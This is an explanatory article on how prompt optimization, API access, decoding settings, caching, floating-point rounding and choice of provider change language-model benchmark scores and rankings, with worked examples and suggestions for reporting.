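A company that builds a model into a product can adjust one prompt until the model does well, instead of averaging over many templates. Sadjoli and colleagues, most of them at the business-software company SAP, argue that anyone choosing a model for a product should optimize the prompt separately for each candidate before comparing them. They presented the study at a conference in July 2025 and released a preprint in April 2026.

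### Why optimize before comparing

The argument has four steps:

1. Companies usually tune their prompts for the model they use.
2. The best prompt differs between models. Claude models, for instance, are said to work well with XML tags (labels in angle brackets).
3. A static prompt therefore tests each model in a form that the company won't use, and the model with the best static score may not be the best one after tuning.
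4. So an evaluator who wants to choose a model should tune first and compare afterwards.

The third step needs evidence, because if tuning raised every model's score by about the same amount, the static ranking would still lead to the right choice of model.

Sadjoli and colleagues call an evaluation model-centric if the prompt stays fixed and only the model changes. This suits someone who wants to know how well a model copes with an ordinary instruction, which was the aim of HELM's developers. In an application-centric evaluation, the prompt changes too, and the aim is to find the best combination of model and prompt for one task. In the notation of the first section,

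$$P_M^*=F(P_0,M,D_{\text{train}},D_{\text{valid}})$$

The optimizer $F$ improves a base prompt $P_0$ using training questions, chooses between versions using validation questions, and returns a prompt $P_M^*$ for model $M$. $F$ should have no access to the test questions. The score $S(M)$ is the model's performance with the prompt $F$ found, though it is often described as the model's maximum performance.

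### TextGrad: rewriting an instruction after criticism

For instructions, they used a method from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, which works like this:

1. The model under test answers a small batch of training questions with the current prompt.
2. A program or another model compares the answers with the correct ones.
3. A critic, usually a stronger model, writes down what is wrong with each answer.
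4. The critic then reads the prompt together with these criticisms and explains how the prompt should change.
5. A further call to the critic rewrites the prompt.
6. The new prompt replaces the old one if it scores higher on the validation questions.

TextGrad is named after gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust a neural network during training, but it uses written advice instead. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison.

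On the object counting task from BIG-Bench Hard, Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% by optimizing its prompt, with GPT-4o as the critic. The original prompt included an instruction to think step by step and a fixed answer format. The optimized prompt added instructions to list every item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the total.

### MIPRO: searching for instructions and examples together

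Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, which also chooses the few-shot examples:

1. A model answers training questions. MIPRO keeps the correct answers, including any written reasoning, and groups them into several sets of examples.
2. Another model reads a summary of the data and some of these examples, and proposes several instructions.
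3. MIPRO tries one instruction with one set of examples on a small batch of questions. It uses the score to update a statistical estimate of which instructions and sets work well, then picks the next combination accordingly. This is Bayesian optimization.
4. From time to time, it tests the most promising combination on the full set of questions. At the end, it returns the best combination that has had a full test.

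Ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 combinations, and the statistical estimate spares the evaluator from testing them all.

In tests of Llama 3 8B on seven tasks, with five runs of each method, the examples usually mattered more than the instruction. For classifying irises by their measurements, accuracy was 41% without optimization, 36% with an optimized instruction and 94% with optimized examples. Instructions mattered more when the task had rules that a few examples couldn't convey. On a question-answering task whose answer format depended on the type of answer, the score rose from 6% to 10% with optimized examples, 15% with an optimized instruction and 23% with both.

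### Five models on eight datasets

Sadjoli and colleagues tested five models from 2024, which they call A to E for confidentiality. A, B and C are closed models, while D and E are open and have 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. GPT-4o was the critic for both optimizers.

TextGrad ran for eight rounds of three steps, with five training questions per step, and checked each new instruction on up to 100 validation questions. MIPRO, in its "light" setting, could use up to 200 training and 300 validation questions. It ran only on the three public datasets. The other five came from the company's own business and cover sorting requests to a digital assistant, answering questions about product documentation, answering customers as a consultant would, turning questions into structured database queries, and extracting data from delivery notes.

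These are the results for optimized instructions, with scores in percent:

| Dataset | Test items | Best model before | Best model after | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | B, 85.0 | D, 93.0 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | C, 97.4 | B, 97.2 | −0.11 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | 833 | C, 86.0 | B | 0.40 |
| Database queries | 56 | C, 66.2 | E, 72.6 | 0.00 |
| Sorting requests | 158 | B and C, 88.6 | B, 89.2 | 0.95 |
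| Product documentation | 61 | A and D, 77.1 | A, 82.4 | 0.53 |
| Consultancy | 74 | C, 68.2 | E, 71.3 | −0.40 |
| Delivery notes | 96 | D, 76.9 | D, 79.4 | 0.40 |

(The MMLU score after optimization is missing here because the paper's table repeats the GSM8K figures in that column, apparently by mistake.)

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Five models make ten pairs. For each pair, one checks whether the same model is ahead in both rankings, and without ties

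$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in reversed order}}{10}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and five reversed pairs out of ten give 0. On delivery notes, the models ranked D, C, E, A, B before optimization and D, B, C, E, A afterwards. Model B overtook C, E and A, so three pairs reversed and seven did not, which gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A tie changes the denominator slightly, which produces values such as 0.11.

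The mean tau was 0.23 for optimized instructions, which means about four in ten pairs were reversed, and 0.36 for instructions with examples, or about three in ten. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that optimization greatly affects rankings and should be a standard part of choosing a model.

With optimized prompts, a different model came first on five of the eight datasets. A company that chose C for its database queries based on the static score and then tuned its prompt would have reached 67.4%, compared with 72.6% for E. On consultancy, tuning lowered C's score, so the company could have kept the old prompt and ended up three points behind E. These gains are useful if they are real.

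### How far the evidence goes

I trust the size of the rank changes much less than the fact that scores changed, because many of the models were nearly tied.

On GSM8K, all five models started within 4.3 points of each other, which is about the margin of error for a score based on 300 questions. On the request-sorting task, one item is worth 0.6 points, and two of the models gained only that much. Tau gives the same weight to a swap in rank between two nearly tied models as to a swap between models 20 points apart.

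In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the wording of the prompt moved a typical model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Some models still moved several places, because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough. Romanou and colleagues found that even their mildest changes to few-shot prompts altered the ranking of six models on roughly half of the tasks. A low tau therefore doesn't show that optimization found the better model. For that, one would want to know how much the ranking changes between two ordinary prompts, and the SAP experiment doesn't include that comparison.

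Sadjoli and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each optimization only once, used one critic and did not test reasoning models. Two other problems concern the internal datasets:

- The database set has only 56 items. All of them were in the test, including those used for training and validation, so E's ten-point gain there may partly come from fitting the prompt to the test.
- GPT-4o graded the documentation and consultancy answers as well as criticizing the prompts. Some of the gains may reflect what GPT-4o likes to read.

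Some improvements also came from fixing the answer format. One GSM8K question asks how many trees a man has left, and the answer is 91. Model D solved it correctly but ended its reply with "91 trees left after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number, 10, and marked the reply wrong. The optimized prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, which solved the problem. This fits the argument by Hua and colleagues that much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. A better rule for extracting answers would have helped every model without any prompt optimization.

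Fixing a model's output format can still matter in a product. When E added explanations to its database queries, the scoring program couldn't read the queries, and a company's software might well have failed too. On delivery notes, B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1% after the optimized prompt stopped it from returning empty values.

Optimization also lowered some scores. Outside MMLU, optimized instructions raised 27 of 35 scores, lowered five and left three unchanged. With examples, five scores rose and five fell. The averages over the five models, in percent, may help explain why optimization looked so good in the first table.

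| | Original instruction | Optimized instruction | Original instruction, random examples | Optimized instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 87.8 | **90.5** | 88.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 90.3 | 96.2 | **96.8** | 94.9 |

The random examples were the ones HELM had picked. Adding the same examples to the original prompt for every model worked better on average than either kind of optimization, so the static prompt in the main comparison was a weak one.

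One odd failure came from E's optimized MMLU prompt, which no longer made clear that the solved examples were examples. E answered all of them before it got to the test question, and the scoring program read the first answer it found, which was for one of the examples.

### Structured prompts on HELM benchmarks

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, November 2025) reports a larger test. It is not fully independent, since Yifan Mai of Stanford is an author of both papers. The test covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. HELM did all the scoring, and the optimizers had no access to the test questions.

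They compared five ways of prompting. The averages are over all models and benchmarks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's prompt without examples or a request to reason | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a prompting library | 61.4% |
| DSPy's layout with a request to reason step by step | 66.2% |
| Reasoning with examples found by random search, or with MIPROv2 | 66.3% |

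Giving each model its best prompting method raised scores by about six points on average, with gains ranging from 2.3 points for o3-mini, the only reasoning model, to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. Nearly all of the gain came from asking the models to reason, which requires no optimization.

Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model was given its own best prompt instead of HELM's. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead, a change that is hard to attribute to chance. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3-mini went from 13 points ahead of Claude to 0.6 behind. The 0.6-point gap is too small to rank the two models with confidence, but the loss of a 13-point lead is a substantial change.

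Model rankings are much more stable here than in the SAP study. The published scores give a mean tau of about 0.75 across the seven benchmarks, with 13 of 105 model pairs reversed. When scores are averaged over the benchmarks, the six models rank in the same order with every method.

In both studies, prompts help some models more than others, this can change which model looks best on a particular task, and tasks with very high scores leave little to gain. Both sets of results also suggest that a decent static prompt captures most of the benefit, although only Aali and colleagues point this out. Sadjoli and colleagues therefore recommend a separate optimized prompt for each model, while Aali and colleagues recommend that leaderboards report results under several prompts.

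### Repeated runs with newer models

Neither study repeated its optimizations. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) ran the optimization three times for each combination of eight models and six optimizers. It tested the models on 559 chess puzzles that were not used in the optimization.

Four models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% and overtaking GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which had both started near 32%. Only these two of the 28 model pairs changed order, giving a tau of 0.86. No optimizer raised Luna's average, and one lowered it by 8.5 points. Luna and Muse Spark were the only two models in the comparison that wrote out long reasoning. Together with o3-mini's small gain, their results suggest that optimization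 matters less for reasoning models, though this evidence comes from only three models.

The result of a single run can be misleading. With one optimizer, Flash Lite averaged 29.1%, but the standard deviation between runs was 3.5 points, larger than the average gain of 2.8 points.

Lesort and colleagues also tested each model with the prompts optimized for other models. The prompt for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, so using it as a static prompt for all models would have been unfair. But the prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven others, so some optimized prompts evidently contain advice useful to any model.

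### The case for static prompts

Giving every model the same prompt is a simple form of equal treatment that anyone can check. Giving every model the same optimizer and budget can also reasonably be called equal treatment, but an optimizer can help some models more than others. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 6.6 points with MIPROv2 and led it by 3.7 with another optimizer, GEPA. The choice of optimizer can thus decide a ranking, just as the choice of a static prompt can.

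Static prompts are also cheaper. Aali and colleagues' most expensive optimization cost less than $10, which is little for a company choosing between five models for one product. But a leaderboard with 100 models and 50 benchmarks would need 5,000 optimizations, plus 50 more for each new model. MIPROv2's prompts were also about 1,800 tokens longer than HELM's, which adds about 25 million tokens per model over all of MMLU.

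The most serious objection is that optimization fits the prompt to the benchmark. Separate test questions prevent the optimizer from learning particular answers, but it can still learn the quirks of the scoring program or the style of the questions. The optimized MMLU prompt in the SAP study asks for a link to "the patient's symptoms", although four of the five subjects don't involve patients. In the chess study, better puzzle scores did not lead to significantly better moves in actual games. The objection is much stronger for a public benchmark meant to measure general ability than for a company whose test resembles its real work, because the company wants a prompt fitted to that work.

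Static prompts therefore seem the better default for general leaderboards. Ideally, a leaderboard would use several prompts and ask models to reason where that suits the task. Optimizing a prompt for each model makes most sense for a company with its own data and a short list of models.

### What to report with an optimized score

Aali and colleagues warn that their results could encourage people to game leaderboards unless evaluators standardize the prompts, report how much searching they did or summarize several prompts. A reader who wants to compare two optimized scores needs to know:

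- the optimizer, its version and settings, and the model that served as critic or proposed the instructions
- the starting prompt and each model's score with it
- the number of training and validation questions, and whether any were also in the test
- the number of prompts tried for each model, and the number of separate optimization runs with the spread of their results
- the rule for choosing the final prompt, including whether the evaluator keeps the old one when the new one does worse
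- the final prompt for each model, and the scoring code

These conditions also have to match. If one developer tries 13 prompts and another tries 1,000, the difference between their scores partly measures effort.

Scores from optimized prompts are also hard to compare fairly with scores from static ones. Aali and colleagues raised Qwen3 4B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 65.4% to 78.8%, and noted that this approaches GPT-4o's 81.7% on HELM's public leaderboard. GPT-4o's prompt there wasn't optimized, so the three-point gap doesn't show how the two models would compare if both had optimized prompts.

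## How request settings and API access change scores

Two evaluators can send identical prompts to the same model and still report different scores. In the formula for $S(M)$, $M$ covers everything between the finished prompt and the reply, including the API, the decoding settings and the hardware.

### When an API returns no probabilities

For log-likelihood scoring, the framework sends the question and an answer option as one text and needs the probability of each token in the option. An API that returns probabilities only for the model's own words is not enough, because the model might write something else. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* therefore requires a completions endpoint, which continues plain text instead of answering chat messages. The endpoint must support the parameters `logprobs`, which returns probabilities, and `echo`, which includes the prompt in the output.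 The user also needs the model's tokenizer.

Chat endpoints don't meet these conditions, so the harness's chat backends can only generate text. Anyone evaluating a model through a chat API must either score its generated answers or, as Biderman and colleagues put it, simply trust the developer's own numbers.

If evaluators use generative scoring for a closed model and log-likelihoods for an open one, the comparison is uneven. Suppose both models can answer 70 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. Log-likelihood scoring always picks an option, so the open model gets about 7.5 of the other 30 right by chance and scores 77.5%. If the closed model gives no answer to ten of those 30 and guesses on the other 20, it gets about five right by chance and scores 75%.

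The mismatch can also favor the closed model, because a model that writes its answer can reason first. On hard questions, reasoning could easily raise its score by more than unanswered questions lower it.

Using generative scoring for both models removes the mismatch, but it suits chat models much better than base models. For an open chat model, the evaluator can measure how much the scoring method changes the score by testing the same model both ways, since a completions endpoint with the chat template applied still gives access to the probabilities.

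Two endpoints that both return text can give different results. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, gives examples. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, with its newer Responses API instead of the standard chat API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard format. The likely reason is that the standard format drops some of the model's earlier reasoning between steps.

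### Temperature

Temperature changes how often the model picks a less probable token. If the model gives token $a$ the probability $p(a)$, then at temperature $T$ it picks $a$ with probability

$$p_T(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to the right letter and 40% to a wrong one. It answers correctly 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. If the probabilities are reversed on another question, it answers that one correctly 40%, 31% and 0% of the time. The average accuracy over the two questions is 50% at every temperature, but the score varies between runs at temperature 1, where the model may get none, one or both right. At temperature 0 it gets exactly one right in every run.

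Epoch AI found that the default temperature for GPQA Diamond was 0 in the LM Evaluation Harness (for models behind an API), 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 in the code OpenAI published with its open gpt-oss models. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Temperature probably matters little for this model and test, though the test's 198 questions are too few to rule out an effect of two or three points.

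A setting may also have no effect. The harness ignores generation settings for log-likelihood tasks, so setting the temperature to 0.8 doesn't change their scores. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

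### Replies that end too early or too late

Most frameworks limit the length of a reply. A reasoning model that reaches the limit before stating an answer usually gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. If 10% of a model's replies are cut off this way and half of those would have been right, its score drops by five percentage points.

The same token limit affects models differently. A model that reasons briefly may never reach it, while one that reasons at length loses points, mostly on the hardest questions. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper GPQA Diamond run. The sample code for a new API backend in LM Evaluation Harness' *API Model Backend* defaults to 256 tokens if the task doesn't set a limit, which is enough for a letter but far too few for a long derivation. A tight limit can be a reasonable test of what a model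 achieves with few tokens, but the score then needs to be labeled that way.

Stop sequences can also end a reply too early, as the blank line in the harness's GSM8K example can. Without a stop sequence, a base model that has answered "B" may continue the pattern of its few-shot examples by inventing another question and answering it with "C". An extraction rule that takes the last letter would then return "C".

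Reasoning text can mislead the extraction rule if the framework doesn't remove it first, as in this invented reply to the Mars question:

```
A looks tempting, since lava can glow red, but the soil
contains rust, so it must be B.
[marker that ends the reasoning]
The answer is B.
```

A rule that takes the first standalone capital letter returns "A" from the whole reply and "B" from the part after the marker. If the length limit cuts the reply off after "glow red", the marker never appears. Code that then searches the unfinished reasoning would score a letter that the full reply rejects.

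### Failed requests

Suppose model A takes a test of 1,000 questions and 5% of its requests fail. It gets 760 of the other 950 questions right. Model B has no failures and gets 770 of 1,000 right.

| Treatment of A's 50 failed requests | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 760 / 950 = 80.0% | 77.0% | A by 3.0 |
| Counted as wrong | 760 / 1,000 = 76.0% | 77.0% | B by 1.0 |
| Rerun, with 20 right answers | 780 / 1,000 = 78.0% | 77.0% | A by 1.0 |

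Timeouts are more common on questions that need long answers, which tend to be hard, which is why model A gets only 20 of the 50 right in the last row. Dropping the failures therefore makes the score too high, and counting them as wrong makes it too low. Dropping them would be roughly correct if they occurred at random.

Counting failed requests as wrong answers also lowers high scores more than low ones. If 5% of requests fail at random, a score that would have been 90% drops by 4.5 points, while one that would have been 40% drops by 2.

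When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure failures. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, a range wide enough to matter when leading models have similar scores.

Rerunning failed requests is the best solution, and Epoch AI does this for its public results except in extreme cases. However, rerunning can introduce a small bias at temperatures above 0. If an evaluator repeats a request until a reply arrives within ten minutes, they score only replies in which the model happened to reason briefly.

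### Caches

Caching makes a score repeatable because a second run reuses the saved replies, but that run won't reflect any update made to the model under the same name.

If a run is interrupted and resumed after a model update, the final score may describe neither version of the model. Suppose an evaluator sends 600 of 1,000 questions in March, when the model gets 82% right, and the run crashes. In June, after an update that lowers the model's accuracy to 74%, the evaluator sends the remaining 400. The combined score is 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 74 = 78.8%. To detect this problem, the evaluator can resend some of the old questions without the cache and compare the replies. A few differences are normal even at temperature 0, but a clear change in accuracy suggests that the model has changed.

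Caches can also mix up replies from different models. The code in LM Evaluation Harness' *LM Base Class* identifies a saved reply by the type of request, the prompt and the generation settings, but not by the model. If two models share a cache file, the second could therefore be scored on the first one's replies wherever these details match. *Response Cache*, the documentation of a related framework, describes a safer design with a separate folder for each model and its arguments. This prevents the mix-up, but it can't detect a model update either if the name stays the same.

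The LM Evaluation Harness skips its cache when the generation settings include `do_sample=True`, because repeated runs at a higher temperature are supposed to differ. But the sample API backend passes on a temperature without checking for that flag. A user who sets only `temperature=0.8` could run a backend written this way five times with the cache on, get the same cached replies each time and wrongly conclude that the model's output is stable.

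### Rounding and batch size

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where they should be identical, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, so (1230 + 4) + 4 is 1230. But 1230 + (4 + 4) is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Language models add up long lists of numbers for every token, usually in a format called BF16, which stores only seven binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in FP32. The resulting rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a reply in which the next token was "know", with 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". With different hardware or batching, "have" won by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the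 model continued the reply from that word instead.

They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
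|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the standard deviation of 9.15 as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. For 12 runs to have a standard deviation that large, the best and worst must be at least 20 points, or six problems, apart.

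The figure is also suspiciously high. If rounding affected each problem independently, the expected standard deviation would be at most about 9.1 points, and only if the model had a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems. The high figure may be partly due to luck, or some configurations may have affected many problems at once.

The effect on MATH500 scores was small, even though over 90% of the first model's replies diverged at some point with BF16. Evidently, either most replies were still graded the same way or the gains and losses canceled out. I would worry about rounding much more on a test of 30 problems than on one of 500. The experiment covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

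Random sampling doesn't remove the problem, but averaging over more runs reduces it. At temperature 0.7, the first model's AIME'24 average over 16 runs had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points with BF16 and 1.2 with FP32. With 64 runs, these fell to 0.4 and 0.7, so FP32 no longer had a visible advantage. Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging several sampled runs or using FP32 for a single run at temperature 0. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, but they also offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

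Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it partly to the timing of parallel threads on the graphics card. The AI company Thinking Machines quotes and rejects their explanation in its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics card gave exactly the same result each time, despite the parallel threads.

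The post blames batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics card can add up a whole list of numbers by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a list between cores and combine the partial sums. The order of additions therefore depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. The argument is convincing for repeated requests to one server, and it fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

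Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a sensible scoring rule would give them the same score. With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, the first version of this software took 55 seconds instead of 26, and an improved version took 42.

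Rounding affects log-likelihood scoring less than generated replies, because the model doesn't write a long reply in which an early token choice affects the rest. It can still change which option scores highest when two are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures these shifts in token probabilities for several models and batch sizes on three NVIDIA cards and Huawei's Ascend 910.

### The same open model from different providers

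Many companies host the same open models, and Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in results. It ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through various providers, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model. The causes were mostly mundane:

- Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, or returned empty or cut-off replies.
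- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off below the length limit they advertised.
- A few replies took longer than ten minutes, and in rare cases the model repeated itself until it reached the limit.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. The experiment therefore partly measures reliability, and it overstates the differences that would remain if an evaluator reran every failure. Truncated replies are a more serious problem than failed requests because they can look like ordinary wrong answers.

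Providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Independent evaluators want to test new models as soon as they come out, so a provider's early bugs may lower the scores they publish for a model. The developer's own API is a useful reference, but evaluators may not want to send it private test questions.

Careful work can avoid large discrepancies. In a separate analysis of selected leading models, Epoch AI found no significant difference between developers' own GPQA scores and its independent results. But the standard error for a single run on 198 questions is about three points, so only a gap of roughly six points or more would count as significant.

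### Variation between runs and between sets of questions

The harness's default standard error is meant to reflect uncertainty from the choice of test questions, not variation between repeated runs. For accuracy, LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics* defines it as the standard deviation of the per-question results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. The harness uses bootstrapping only for metrics that aren't simple averages.

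Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions right, but one always answers the same 50 correctly and the other has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The LM Evaluation Harness reports a standard error of 5.0 points for both. On a second run, the first model would score exactly 50% again, while the second could easily score 45% or 55%.

If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gets question $i$ right, and the evaluator averages $R$ runs over $n$ questions, the full standard error is

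$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{1}{R}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\Big]}$$

where the bar means an average over the questions. $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and the other term reflects its inconsistency between runs. With one run, the harness's figure estimates the total and can't separate the two.

Suppose $n$ is 198, $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is 0.10 and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.08, which fits a model that scores about 76%. The variation between single runs is 2.0 points and the full standard error is 3.0 points. Averaging 16 runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation to 0.5 points, but the full standard error falls only to 2.3 points, because the test still has the same 198 questions.

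When two models answer the same questions, much of the effect of question choice cancels out in the comparison, and repeated runs become more valuable, but they don't correct a fault that affects every run alike. For example, if a provider cuts off long replies, 16 runs will produce very similar scores that are all too low.
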